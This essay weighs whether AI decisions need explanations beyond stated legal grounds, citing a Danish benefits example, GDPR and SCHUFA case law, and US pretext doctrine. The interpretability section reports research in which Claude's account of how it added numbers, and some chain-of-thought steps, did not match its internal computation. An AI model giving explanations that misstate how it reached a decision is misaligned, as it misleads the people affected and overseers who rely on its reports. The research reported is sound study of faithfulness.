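# The comparison with human decision-makers in debates over the right to an explanation of AI decisions

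## What is being compared, and what counts as an explanation?

A right to an explanation is a legal right to learn how or why a decision that affects you was made. Some recent data protection and AI laws contain such rights, though lawyers still dispute what form they take. A much older rule, the duty to give reasons, requires judges and public bodies to state the grounds for their decisions. Computer systems now make or draft some of the decisions these rules cover, and lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what an adequate explanation of such a decision would contain. Much of the disagreement involves a comparison with human decision-makers. Courts do not ask a judge or an official for an account of what happened in their brain, and some writers infer that nobody needs an account of a machine's inner workings either.

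A routine case under Danish social law illustrates the difficulty. A parent who stays at home with a sick child applies to the municipality for compensation for lost earnings. The statute compensates people who look after a child under 18 with a substantial and permanent impairment or a "serious, chronic or long-term" illness, if the child's condition makes care at home necessary and a parent is the most suitable person to give it. The municipality refuses on the ground that the illness is not "serious, chronic or long-term", and the parent wants to know why.

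The example is hypothetical but follows real casework. In many decisions like it, officials read a written file, look up how earlier cases were decided and draft a letter, and software can do much of this work. A caseworker could read the file and write the refusal letter herself, or a language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, could process the same file and draft the same letter for an official to sign.

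### Three answers to the parent

Someone could answer the parent with a causal explanation, an account of the processes that produced the decision. For the caseworker, it would describe how light from the page reached her eye, groups of neurons fired, and her fingers pressed the keys. A causal explanation of the machine's decision would describe how the software turned the file into numbers, multiplied and added them billions of times, and produced the words of the letter. Even if such an explanation were true in every detail, the parent still wouldn't know whether the refusal was right.

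The caseworker could also give her motivating reasons, the considerations on which she actually based her decision. She compared the diagnosis with a list of conditions the municipality treats as serious and did not find it there. She also noticed that the child had attended school for most of the year, and she concluded that the illness was not serious enough.

A lawyer for the parent will instead care whether the illness really falls outside the statute. Whether the medical facts and the correct reading of the rule support the refusal does not depend on what anyone was thinking. Facts and rules that actually support a decision are justifying reasons, which philosophers usually call normative reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) explains them, in T. M. Scanlon's phrase, as considerations that count in favour of acting in a certain way.

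Motivating and justifying reasons are easy to confuse because they often coincide. Sarid and Ben-Zvi (2023), in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, distinguish them with an example. A lactose-intolerant woman declines a piece of cake because she mistakenly believes that it contains milk. Her belief and her intolerance give her a motivating reason, but she has no justifying reason, since nothing about the actual cake counts against eating it. A causal explanation of her behaviour would instead describe parts of the brain and groups of neurons, without giving any reason for or against eating the cake.

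The caseworker can make the same kind of mistake. If she misreads the file and takes weekly seizures for yearly ones, she has a motivating reason to refuse and perhaps no justifying one. A decision can also have a justifying reason that did not motivate it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a corrupt Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The tax may well reduce child obesity, which would justify it, but that is not why she introduced it. Likewise, a caseworker might refuse the parent out of irritation at a rude phone call, even though the diagnosis falls outside the statute and the law supports the refusal. If her letter cites only the diagnosis, she has given a pretext, a stated reason that conceals the real one.

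Stated reasons are whatever a decision-maker says or writes in support of a decision. The parent sees only these reasons, which may not match the reasons that moved the decision-maker or the reasons that justify the result.

Philosophers disagree about how deep the distinction between motivating and normative reasons goes. On one influential view, the terms mark two roles that the same consideration can play. On another, motivating reasons are states of mind and normative reasons are facts. That disagreement doesn't matter for the parent's case. Philosophers also disagree about whether a fact that nobody was in a position to know can bear on what someone ought to do, and this question has practical consequences. Suppose a laboratory result showing that the illness was chronic got lost in the post. Given all the facts, the municipality ought to have paid, but given only what was in the file,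 its refusal was sensible. A body that hears the parent's appeal has to know whether it is judging the refusal against all the facts or only against the file.

The diagnosis may well influence a language model's output, but saying that the model decided "in the light of" the diagnosis, as a person does, is a stronger claim. Researchers often call an explanation faithful if it names the factors that actually influenced the output, whether or not the system has anything that counts as a reason.

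### How a language model produces a letter

A neural network is a program that consists mostly of numbers. It multiplies its numerical inputs by stored values called weights, sums the results and passes them through many layers to an output. Programmers do not choose the weights themselves but write a training procedure that adjusts them over a huge number of examples until the outputs come close to the desired ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of these systems, observes that people therefore specify how such a system learns but not what it learns.

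A language model is a neural network that developers have trained on text. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes its workings roughly as follows. The model converts the input's tokens, which are words or fragments of words, into lists of numbers. These lists serve as a kind of shared memory that each layer in turn reads from and adds to. Some components carry information from one word to another, so that "it" in the caseworker's notes can pick up content from "the illness" a line earlier. Others further process the information accumulated at each word. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token that could come next. The software uses the scores to pick one, appends it to the text and runs the computation again. A refusal letter of 300 words takes several hundred such rounds, and none of them stores the grounds for the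 refusal in a form that an official could later read.

### Ways of finding out what produced the output

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to identify the internal parts and steps by which a trained neural network produces its output. Barez and colleagues require such work to examine the inside of the model, not only the relation between inputs and outputs. They also require it to support causal claims through intervention, in which researchers switch off or alter a component and watch what changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, adds the requirement that a mechanistic explanation predict what the model will do on new examples.

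Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a simple example. The company's researchers asked its model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Inside the model they found one pattern of activity that represented Dallas being in Texas, and another that represented Austin being the capital of Texas. Such patterns are called features, and connected sets of them are called circuits. When the researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the output changed from Austin to Sacramento. Without that swap, they could not have ruled out that the model had memorised the answer and that the Texas activity had no effect on it. In the parent's case, a comparable finding might be a feature for "mild illness" that is activated by the note about school attendance, and whose removal turns the refusal into an award.

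This is a causal explanation, but a selective one, since it leaves out the billions of individual multiplications. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) draws a comparison with the life sciences, where one researcher studies organs and another the channels in a cell's membrane, and argues that no level of description has a unique claim to be the mechanism. The level of description also matters when explaining human decisions. A report on the caseworker's neurons sounds absurd as an answer to the parent partly because it describes the decision at such a low level. Finding that the refusal depended on the family's nationality would also be a causal explanation, and it would be clearly relevant.

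For now such findings are hard to obtain. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to understand what they saw for a prompt of only tens of words, and their method captured only a fraction of the computation. A model writes a letter of refusal over many tokens. Barez and colleagues, who cover work up to the middle of 2026, report that behaviour of this kind is still difficult to analyse, and that most methods for tracing circuits account for the choice of one particular token.

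Simpler methods rank the inputs without examining the model's internal workings. Sawant and Krejčí describe two that are widely used, LIME and SHAP. LIME varies the input slightly, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula that imitates the model for similar inputs. SHAP uses cooperative game theory, the mathematics of dividing a joint payoff among players. It treats each input as a player and estimates its contribution across different combinations of inputs. For the parent's file, either method might rank the diagnosis first, hospital admissions second and the child's age further down. The rankings can mislead when inputs depend on one another, as diagnosis and admissions do, and two systems of similar accuracy can yield quite different rankings on the same data. Even a correct ranking would not show how the model got from the diagnosis to "not serious".

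The counterfactual test also works from the outside, by running the decision again with a single fact changed to see whether the outcome changes. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), a report by lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues hold that a legally useful explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing one of them would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases came out differently. The parent might ask whether another diagnosis would have led to payment, or why a neighbour with a similar child receives it. An official could investigate both questions by running altered files through the system. The system is easier to test this way than a caseworker, who cannot decide the case again as though she had never seen it. To make the test possible, the municipality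 has to keep the file and the same version of the software.

Finally, one can ask the decision-maker for a self-report, which is its own account of why it decided as it did. The caseworker gives one when the parent telephones, and a language model generates one when a user asks. The model generates this account token by token, like any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the account matches the computation behind the earlier answer.

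An explanation can soundly justify an answer without faithfully describing how the answer was produced. When Anthropic's researchers had Claude add 36 and 59, it correctly answered 95. Their tracing revealed two parallel pathways, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that determined its last digit. When they asked Claude how it had arrived at 95, it instead described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which also gives 95. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it.

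The same can happen in a chain of thought, the written reasoning that a language model produces before its answer. The researchers found internal steps that matched the written ones when the model worked out the square root of 0.64. For the cosine of a large number, the written steps sometimes included a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of inside the model. Their tools captured only part of the model's internal processing, so failing to find a trace is weaker evidence than finding a match.

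### The disputed argument

In these terms, the argument from human decision-makers runs:

1. A duty to give reasons, or an explanation right, calls for the grounds of a decision: the facts, the rule, and how the one falls under the other.
2. Courts accept such grounds from judges and officials, and never demand a causal explanation of what went on in their brains.
3. An AI system can state grounds of the same kind, and the person concerned can check them against the file and the law.
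4. So an authority can give a legally sufficient explanation of an AI decision without mechanistic interpretability.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues made an early version of the comparison when they wrote that an explanation does not require knowing how bits flow through a machine, any more than it requires knowing how signals pass through a person's neurons. But they expected the explanation to be causal in one respect, because it had to hold up under counterfactual tests. Some administrative lawyers require less and treat the stated legal grounds as enough.

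The closely related universal inscrutability argument holds that human minds are as opaque as AI systems, so opacity is no special objection to AI decisions. Someone can accept the four lines above without accepting this argument if they think that caseworkers know their own reasons and that the law doesn't require an account of what happens in their brains. Sarid and Ben-Zvi, who named the argument, reject it, arguing that people can state their motivating reasons while inscrutable algorithms provide none. They were considering systems that only output a prediction, such as the likelihood that a defendant will reoffend. A language model can also write a page of reasons for either refusing to pay the parent or paying.

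The first main reply is that this fluent self-report may be unreliable. The grounds in the machine's letter may have little to do with the factors that produced the refusal, so a parent who checks them against the statute may be checking something that played no part in the decision. The second main reply is that no one is accountable for the reasons in the machine's letter. A parent can question a caseworker who signs a refusal, and a court can hold the municipality to what she wrote. On this view, a machine-written reason is deficient even when it is accurate, because no person has vouched for it as their own.

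## What must a human judge or official say, and when do courts look behind it?

Courts never ask for a causal explanation of what happened in the brain of a judge or official, and the argument from human decision-makers relies partly on this fact. It also relies on the claim that courts accept the grounds that judges and officials state, which is not always true. In several fields of law, courts have established ways of finding out that a stated reason is false. Legal systems also differ over who must give reasons and how full those reasons must be.

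### What the duty requires

In the Danish parent's case, the refusal letter must comply with sections 22 to 24 of the Public Administration Act. The municipality must cite the legal rule behind its decision. If the rule gives it discretion, it must also state the main considerations that determined how it used that discretion. Where necessary, it must briefly describe the facts it treated as important. These reasons must cover the whole decision. The municipality may use standard phrases as long as it connects them to the particular case. A letter that only repeats that the illness is not "serious, chronic or long-term" would probably fall short. The municipality could do better by naming the diagnosis, citing its list of serious conditions and explaining how this child's illness differs from those on the list. If it refuses because of a formal defect, such as a missing doctor's certificate,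 it need only point that out.

Danish law also requires the reasons to be truthful, meaning that they must correctly state the grounds supporting the decision. If the caseworker refuses out of irritation at a phone call and cites only the diagnosis, her letter is truthful if "the grounds" are whatever supports the refusal in law, but not if they are the considerations she acted on. The second reading fits the Act better, because the Act requires the reasons to state the considerations that determined the exercise of discretion, and irritation was one of them.

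Other European rules use similar language. Under Germany's Administrative Procedure Act of 1976, a written or electronic decision generally needs a statement of the essential factual and legal reasons that led to it. Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the EU's administration to give reasons, which must include the considerations of fact and law that determined the decision. French constitutional law requires reasons only for punitive sanctions, but a statute of 1979 and a code of 2016 extend the duty to other administrative decisions, and the authority must state its legal and factual considerations in writing. Read literally, the Danish, German and EU rules all require motivating reasons. An authority would break them by giving excellent reasons that had played no part in its decision, though a court that saw only the decision letter could not tell.

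An authority generally owes a fuller explanation when its decision interferes more with someone's life, or when the law leaves the authority more discretion. Sarid and Ben-Zvi point out that modern administrative law puts great weight on giving reasons but does not require them for every decision.

Public bodies in Britain have no general duty to give reasons, but many individual statutes impose one, and judges add one where fairness requires it. Judges must also give reasons for their own decisions. In *Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies* (1999), the buyers of a flat had sued over a negligent valuation, and expert witnesses disagreed about the state of the building. The trial judge preferred the valuers' experts without explaining why. The Court of Appeal ordered a new trial and gave two purposes for the duty: the losing party needs to know why they lost, partly to see whether they have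 grounds for an appeal, and a judge who has to write out reasons is more likely to reach a decision that the evidence supports.

The same court accepted that a judge cannot always give reasons for preferring one witness to another. When experts exchange arguments, the judge must engage with them and explain her preference. When two eyewitnesses simply contradict each other, it may be enough in English law for her to report her impression by saying that she believed one of them, because there may be nothing else to say.

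In *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017), the UK Supreme Court applied the duty to give reasons to elected councillors. They had approved about 600 homes in a protected landscape, against their planning officers' advice to allow fewer. The Court of Appeal quashed the permission because the council had not adequately explained why it departed from that advice, and the Supreme Court dismissed the council's appeal. Reasons can be brief and need address only the main issues in dispute, but they must leave no genuine doubt about what the authority decided and why. Comparing councils with ministers, the court added that the content of the duty should not in principle depend on the procedure by which an authority reaches its decision. Lawyers who want a single standard for people and machines have since used this remark to support their argument.

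In the United States, a federal agency that denies a written application must normally give at least a brief statement of its grounds, but it must make formal findings only in certain proceedings. A federal judge who tries a civil case without a jury must state findings of fact and conclusions of law. Judges must also explain the sentences they impose, which is one reason Deeks, in *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), expects them to ask how a tool that predicts reoffending produced its score.

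### Why American courts do not question the decision-maker

American judges have explained why they do not inquire into an official's thinking. *United States v. Morgan* (1941) concerned the rates that market agencies could charge for their services at the Kansas City Stockyards. The Secretary of Agriculture had lowered the maximum rates in 1933, and the agencies sued. At the trial, their lawyers questioned the Secretary in person about how thoroughly he had studied the enormous record and whom he had consulted. They also emphasised a memorandum in the agencies' favour that he had disregarded.

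The Supreme Court held that the Secretary should never have had to answer questions. It reasoned that examining a judge in this way would destroy judicial responsibility, and that an official who decides disputes much as a judge does deserves the same respect. The agencies also alleged bias, because the Secretary had criticised an earlier ruling in a letter to the *New York Times*. The justices replied that the law assumes that both judges and cabinet officers are conscientious people who can decide a case fairly on its own facts.

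The reasoning in *Morgan* concerns how one branch of government should treat another. The Secretary had described his thinking under oath, and the justices did not hold that it was unknowable. Anyone who wants to extend the rule to software must therefore justify it differently or argue that software has an independence worth protecting.

In *SEC v. Chenery Corp* (1943), the Supreme Court held that courts should judge an agency's decision by the grounds the agency gave when it acted. This gives courts something to review even if they may not question the official. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, had approved a plan to reorganise a utility holding company. The company's managers had bought preferred stock while the plan was pending, and the Commission refused to let that stock take part in the reorganisation on equal terms. It conceded that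 the managers had bought the stock honestly, openly and at a fair price, but it read earlier court decisions as forbidding such purchases. The Court found no such rule in those decisions.

The Commission's lawyers then made the better argument that managers control the timing of a reorganisation and that the Commission's long experience with reorganisations justified a strict rule. The Supreme Court accepted that the Commission had broad powers to deal with abuses of this kind. But the Commission had not relied on its experience when it made its decision, and the Court had to judge it by "what the Commission did, not by what it might have done".

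A reviewing court can uphold a lower court's decision for justifying reasons that the judge never mentioned, but it can uphold an agency's order only for the reasons the agency stated. An appeal court affirms a correct result even if the judge below gave a wrong reason, since it would be wasteful to send the case back for the judge to reach the same result for a different reason. It can't do this when the result depends on a fact that only a jury could find and no jury has found. The justices treated an agency's policy judgement similarly, because Congress gave that judgement to the agency and a court cannot make it on the agency's behalf.

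Courts also uphold statutes on grounds that Congress never gave, so agencies are the exception. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* (2007) explains the exception by political accountability, because the rule ensures that the officials who answer for a decision, not just the agency's lawyers, have adopted its grounds. *Chenery Unmasked* criticises the rule as too categorical, because courts can sometimes sensibly rely on reasons an agency gives later.

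An agency that loses in court can try again. After its defeat the Commission reconsidered the matter, gave a new rationale and reached the same result, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1947. The new rationale is unlikely to have been the Commission's original reason. The rule still gives the affected person reasons that responsible officials have endorsed and that a court can test. Such reasons also commit those officials in later cases, as the legal theorist Frederick Schauer has argued.

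### Juries

A jury usually gives no reasons. In an ordinary English or American criminal trial, the jurors announce a verdict of guilty or not guilty, and their discussions stay private. Rule 606(b) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence bars jurors, with a few exceptions, from testifying about their deliberations in order to overturn the verdict. Defenders of the rule argue that jurors speak more freely in private, that losing parties would otherwise pester them, and that verdicts have to become final. In *Tanner v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court applied the rule to claims that several jurors had drunk heavily and taken drugs during a fraud trial, and refused to require a hearing at which jurors would testify about this conduct.

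The legal system compensates for unexplained jury verdicts with controls before the verdict, such as jury selection, rules of evidence and the judge's instructions. In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights accepted verdicts without reasons only if the accused can understand the verdict from other material, such as the indictment and the judge's questions to the jury. Juries are a closer human parallel to an unexplained machine output than judges are, but they are temporary groups of citizens whom the parties helped to choose and who normally decide only one case.

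### How courts establish that a stated reason is false

Under the presumption of regularity, American courts assume that officials have acted properly until someone shows otherwise. A judicial opinion in the Environmental Law Reporter (1971) describes the presumption as particularly strong.

In *Overton Park* (1971), the Supreme Court explained when a challenger can look behind an official's decision. The Secretary of Transportation had approved an interstate highway that would take 26 acres of a public park in Memphis. Congress had forbidden such routes unless there was no feasible and prudent alternative, and the Secretary made no formal findings on the point. When opponents sued, the government relied on affidavits prepared for the lawsuit. The Court rejected these as after-the-fact rationalisations and told the trial court to examine the full record the Secretary had when he decided.

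If that record did not explain the decision, the trial court could require the officials who took part to testify. The Supreme Court distinguished *Morgan*, where the Secretary of Agriculture had made findings at the time. When such findings exist, inquiry into an official's mental processes requires a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior", so an official who gives reasons is less exposed to questioning than one who writes nothing down.

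Challengers made such a showing in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, had decided that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship. His only stated reason was that the Department of Justice had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, a law that protects minority voters. Early in the litigation, Ross filed a memorandum disclosing that he had been considering the question for some time and that his own department had asked the Justice Department whether it would make the request. The challengers demanded the rest of the file, and the government agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal documents to the record.

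The Supreme Court could follow the decision almost step by step from these pages and further evidence. Ross began working towards a citizenship question about a week after he took office, and nothing in the record linked the project to voting rights at that stage. His director of policy did not know why Ross wanted the question, but thought it his own job to "find the best rationale". The director approached the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office in the Justice Department, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act, without success. The Justice Department's civil rights lawyers showed interest only after Ross himself had contacted the Attorney General. Commerce staff and advisers contributed heavily to the letter requesting the question. The Justice Department declined the Census Bureau's offer to discuss other ways of meeting the need for data.

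The Supreme Court saw nothing improper in any single step and held that Ross's choice was reasonable given the evidence before him. But the stated reason did not match the history of the decision and seemed "contrived", so the Court sent the matter back to the department. As with the corrupt Chancellor's tax, a decision may have adequate justifying reasons and still rest on a pretext. The justices did not identify the true reason. The trial judge had found that Ross acted for reasons unknown but unrelated to voting rights, and Ross never gave a deposition. A court can thus show that a stated reason is false without learning what actually moved the decision-maker.

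The ruling is narrow, because the Supreme Court accepted that officials often have unstated political motives alongside their stated ones and held that these alone do not invalidate a decision. According to the court-news website SCOTUSblog, Chief Justice Roberts needed the four liberal justices for his majority on this point. Justice Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down agency action as pretextual. *The Supreme Court's Fractured Decision on the Citizenship Question* (2019), a commentary from the Independent Women's Forum, a conservative advocacy group, cites his objection with approval. Justice Alito went further, and denied that federal judges had any authority to ask whether Ross's reasons were "his only reasons or his real reasons", in a passage quoted in WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*. The government dropped the question a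 few weeks later, when it faced an imminent deadline for printing the forms.

Judges look for pretext far more routinely in jury selection. Lawyers in an American trial can remove a limited number of potential jurors without giving a reason, but since *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986) prosecutors may not remove anyone because of race. If their choices suggest discrimination, they must offer a race-neutral reason, and the trial judge decides whether it is genuine.

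*Foster v. Chatman* (2016) shows how such a reason can be discredited. Georgia prosecutors had removed all four black candidates from the jury that sentenced Timothy Foster to death in 1987, and had given the trial judge a long list of reasons. Almost two decades later, Foster's lawyers obtained the prosecution's file under the state's open-records law. Someone had highlighted the black candidates' names in green and marked each with a "B". Five of the six names on a list headed "definite NO's" were those of black candidates. The justices also found that the prosecutors' reasons failed when they compared the candidates who were removed with those who were accepted. For example, the prosecutors claimed to have removed one black woman partly because she was close in age to Foster, but she was 34, he was a teenager, and they had accepted a white juror of 21.

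Comparing candidates this way is a rough version of the counterfactual test. Nobody could rerun the selection with the woman's race changed, so the justices looked for white candidates to whom the same reason applied. In *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019), they also compared how the prosecutor had questioned people. He asked the five black candidates he removed a total of 145 questions, and the eleven white jurors who served a total of 12.

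Employment law has had its own procedure for exposing pretexts since *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). A worker or applicant first presents facts that suggest discrimination. The employer must then state a lawful reason for what it did, and the worker can try to prove that this reason is a pretext. In Green's case, the company said it had refused to rehire him, a black mechanic, because he took part in an unlawful protest against it. The Court said that evidence that the company had kept or rehired white workers who did comparable things would be especially relevant to showing pretext.

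In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000), a company claimed it had dismissed a 57-year-old supervisor for keeping poor attendance records. He produced evidence that his records were accurate and testified that a manager involved in the dismissal had told him he was so old he must have come over on the Mayflower. The Supreme Court held that jurors who disbelieve an employer's explanation may, but need not, infer from its falsity that the employer was hiding discrimination. Private managers have no protection like the one in *Morgan*, and lawyers routinely question them under oath about why they dismissed someone.

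The US Supreme Court has once made an exception even to the secrecy of jury deliberations, in *Peña-Rodriguez v. Colorado* (2017). A jury had convicted a man of harassment and unlawful sexual contact involving two teenage sisters. After the trial, two jurors told his lawyer that a third, a former police officer, had said during deliberations that he thought the defendant was guilty because he was Mexican and because, in the juror's view, Mexican men take whatever they want. They said he had also dismissed the alibi witness as "an illegal", although the witness had testified that he was a legal resident. Colorado's courts refused to consider the two jurors' sworn statements because the state had the same secrecy rule as the federal courts.

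The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to three. It held that if a juror clearly states that he relied on racial stereotypes or hostility to convict, the constitutional right to an impartial jury requires that the trial judge be allowed to consider evidence of that statement. Offhand remarks are not enough, and the prejudice must have been a significant motive for the juror's vote. The challenger therefore has to be lucky enough that the juror voiced his motive and that a colleague is willing to report it.

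These courts relied on documents, the order of events, comparisons between similar people and what colleagues had heard, and needed no evidence about anyone's brain. The premise that courts accept stated grounds from human decision-makers therefore needs qualifying. Courts presume that the grounds are genuine but let a challenger rebut that presumption, which is harder to do against a government department than against an employer. This matters for machines because they may leave less of the evidence a challenger needs. Ross's staff left thousands of pages because they had to persuade one another over many months, whereas a language model can draft the parent's refusal in a few seconds without writing to anyone.

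## What do explanation laws require when a machine decides?

The Danish Public Administration Act applies to the parent's refusal letter whether a caseworker or a language model drafted it. Other laws apply only when a machine takes part. Their wording matters to the argument from human decision-makers because legislators could have required a causal explanation from machines, even though courts never require one from people. Legislators mostly haven't done so, but several of these laws require an explanation of the factors or principles that actually produced the result, which is more than a sound legal justification.

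### Decisions that no human really takes

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 restricts decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French statute that barred courts from relying solely on automated processing when a decision involved assessing someone's behaviour. The GDPR allows decisions covered by Article 22 only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the organisation relies on contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

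Whether Article 22 covers the parent's case depends on what the official does before she signs. Europe's data protection authorities wrote in their 2017 guidelines that human involvement must be more than "a token review". Article 22 applies if she signs every draft unread, but not if she reads the file and considers whether the draft is right, because the decision is then hers.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union extended the rule to companies that only supply a score, holding that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A court might treat a language model's draft refusals the same way if officials hardly ever depart from them, although the 2023 case concerned a number from an outside company, not a letter.

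People subject to such decisions have a right under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR to "meaningful information about the logic involved". "Logic" could refer to the computation, the policy behind it, or the reasoning in one person's case. The GDPR mentions an explanation of the individual decision only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble and not binding by itself. Lawyers therefore disagreed for years about whether people could demand an explanation of their own case or only a general description of the system.

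These provisions may change. The United Kingdom, which had kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, replaced Article 22 in February 2026 with rules that permit most significant automated decisions with safeguards. The European Commission has also proposed amendments to the GDPR, which were still under negotiation in the summer of 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case.

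### The procedure and principles actually applied

The Court of Justice settled much of the argument about "logic" on 27 February 2025, in a case about a mobile phone contract. An Austrian operator had refused a customer the contract, which cost €10 a month, because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the legal commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good, so the score alone could not explain why she had failed the check. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not giving her meaningful information about the logic involved. When she tried to enforce that ruling, another court asked the Court of Justice exactly what the company had to tell her.

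The Court of Justice of the European Union answered that the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied". According to the court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. The legal information service Mondaq reports that the same applies to complex mathematical formulas.

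This supports part of the argument from human decision-makers. The Court excused the company from giving the customer a full causal explanation, and also held that such an explanation would not meet the company's duty. A report on the caseworker's neurons would not help the parent for much the same reason.

The Court's words "actually applied" count against another part of the argument, because they require a faithful explanation of the decision. Suppose that a company's system rejects a customer because of her postcode, and an employee then notices an unpaid bill in her file that would have been a good ground for refusal. A letter citing the bill would give a justifying reason that the customer could check against her own records, but it would breach the duty because the system did not rely on the bill. A faithful explanation may still be short and in ordinary language.

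The Court also said that it could be appropriate to explain a decision by telling the customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is the counterfactual test, which a company can run without looking inside its model. The test shows which facts mattered, but a list of those facts may not describe the "principles" that connect them. If changing the postcode turns a refusal into an acceptance, the customer still doesn't know whether the system treats her district as a sign of low income or of frequent moves.

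Companies often reply that their scoring methods are trade secrets. The Court held that a company must then give the disputed information to a supervisory authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. National law may not contain a general rule that bars access to trade secrets. A judge may therefore examine technical material that the customer never receives. Software has no protection like the one *Morgan* gives American officials. In May 2025 an Austrian court applied the ruling and, as Rijo reports, gave a credit agency four weeks to supply adequate information.

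### What SCHUFA must say about weighting

"Principles actually applied" is still a vague phrase, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice had to make it more precise when it decided four cases against SCHUFA, a large German credit bureau, on 21 October 2026. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will meet their obligations by comparing the data it holds on them with groups of people who had similar data in the past.

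*Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the leading case, in which a man received a letter from SCHUFA in 2023 with a table of all the scores it had sent to companies about him over the previous twelve months. For each score, the table gave a probability and rated the risk from "++" down to a minus sign for several types of data, such as earlier payment problems, recent credit activity and the length of his credit history. His probabilities for enquiries from the same bank varied between 2.13% and 22.43%, and the letter did not explain why.

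The Federal Court of Justice held that such a letter is inadequate if the scores counted as automated decisions. SCHUFA would have to explain the criteria behind each rating, how it weights the types of data, and obvious puzzles such as why the man's scores differed so much. Following the Court of Justice, the German judges did not require a complex formula or an account of every step in the calculation. According to Rijo's report on the written judgments, *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (2026), the judges also rejected SCHUFA's general claim that explaining the weighting would reveal a protected algorithm.

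For a simple scoring system, this duty nearly requires disclosing the mechanism. If a system awards points for each criterion and adds them up, someone who knows the criteria and their weights knows almost everything about how it works. SCHUFA began moving to a new score with twelve criteria in spring 2026, and it could in principle print the weights on one page.

A neural network has no such list, because its stored weights do not correspond to types of data. The influence of one fact also depends on the others. For example, a hospital admission may matter a lot with one diagnosis and hardly at all with another. To state the weighting in the parent's case, an authority would have to estimate it with a method such as SHAP. The German judges were not dealing with a neural network, so it is unclear whether they would accept an approximate ranking as an explanation of how the data were weighted.

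SCHUFA formally won all four appeals. The appeal court in Dresden had ordered it to disclose the weighting without asking whether the scores had affected anyone. The Federal Court of Justice sent the cases back because the right to an explanation arises only if a company relied decisively on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It also held that the GDPR gives no right to learn a score's informative value, meaning how scientifically robust the scoring model is. A person can therefore find out how SCHUFA weighted their data without being able to tell whether that weighting predicts anything.

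The claimant has to prove that the score was decisive, but rarely knows what happened inside the bank. The judges therefore held that if SCHUFA sent a score to a company and the company made an unfavourable decision at around the same time, a court will presume that the score was the main cause unless SCHUFA rebuts this. SCHUFA's side had objected that banks have a legal duty to assess creditworthiness for themselves. The judges replied that this duty does not show how much weight the score carries in practice. American courts, by contrast, apply a presumption of regularity to public officials, which lets them infer from an official's duty that she carried it out.

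Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, a commentary for the German news site netzpolitik.org, welcomes the presumption but argues that requiring a concrete disadvantage reduces a right of self-determination to a tool for limiting damage after the event. The duty to give reasons has the same limit, since the parent cannot demand reasons before the municipality has decided. But the criticism has some force for machines in particular, because a credit bureau applies one method to millions of people and could describe it in advance, whereas a caseworker often works out her view of an illness only when she has the file in front of her.

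### Article 86 and its uncertain date

Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't cover the parent's case if the official reads the model's draft properly before signing it. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act was written for such cases. It applies when an organisation takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits, which probably include the parent's compensation.

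Under Article 86, the person can demand a clear and meaningful account of the AI system's role in reaching the decision and of the decision's "main elements". Neither requirement refers to the inner workings of the model. The system might sort files, recommend a result or write the whole letter. The main elements of a refusal could well be the diagnosis, the statutory test and the conclusion that the illness is not serious enough. On this reading, Article 86 requires little beyond what Danish law already demands of the municipality, and it fits the argument from human decision-makers better than the other European provisions do.

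Even so, an accurate account of the AI system's role depends on what people did. If the municipality writes that the official "consulted" the tool when she approved two hundred drafts in an afternoon, its explanation is false even if every legal ground in the letter is sound. An applicant could expose this with ordinary evidence, such as records of when the official opened and signed each file.

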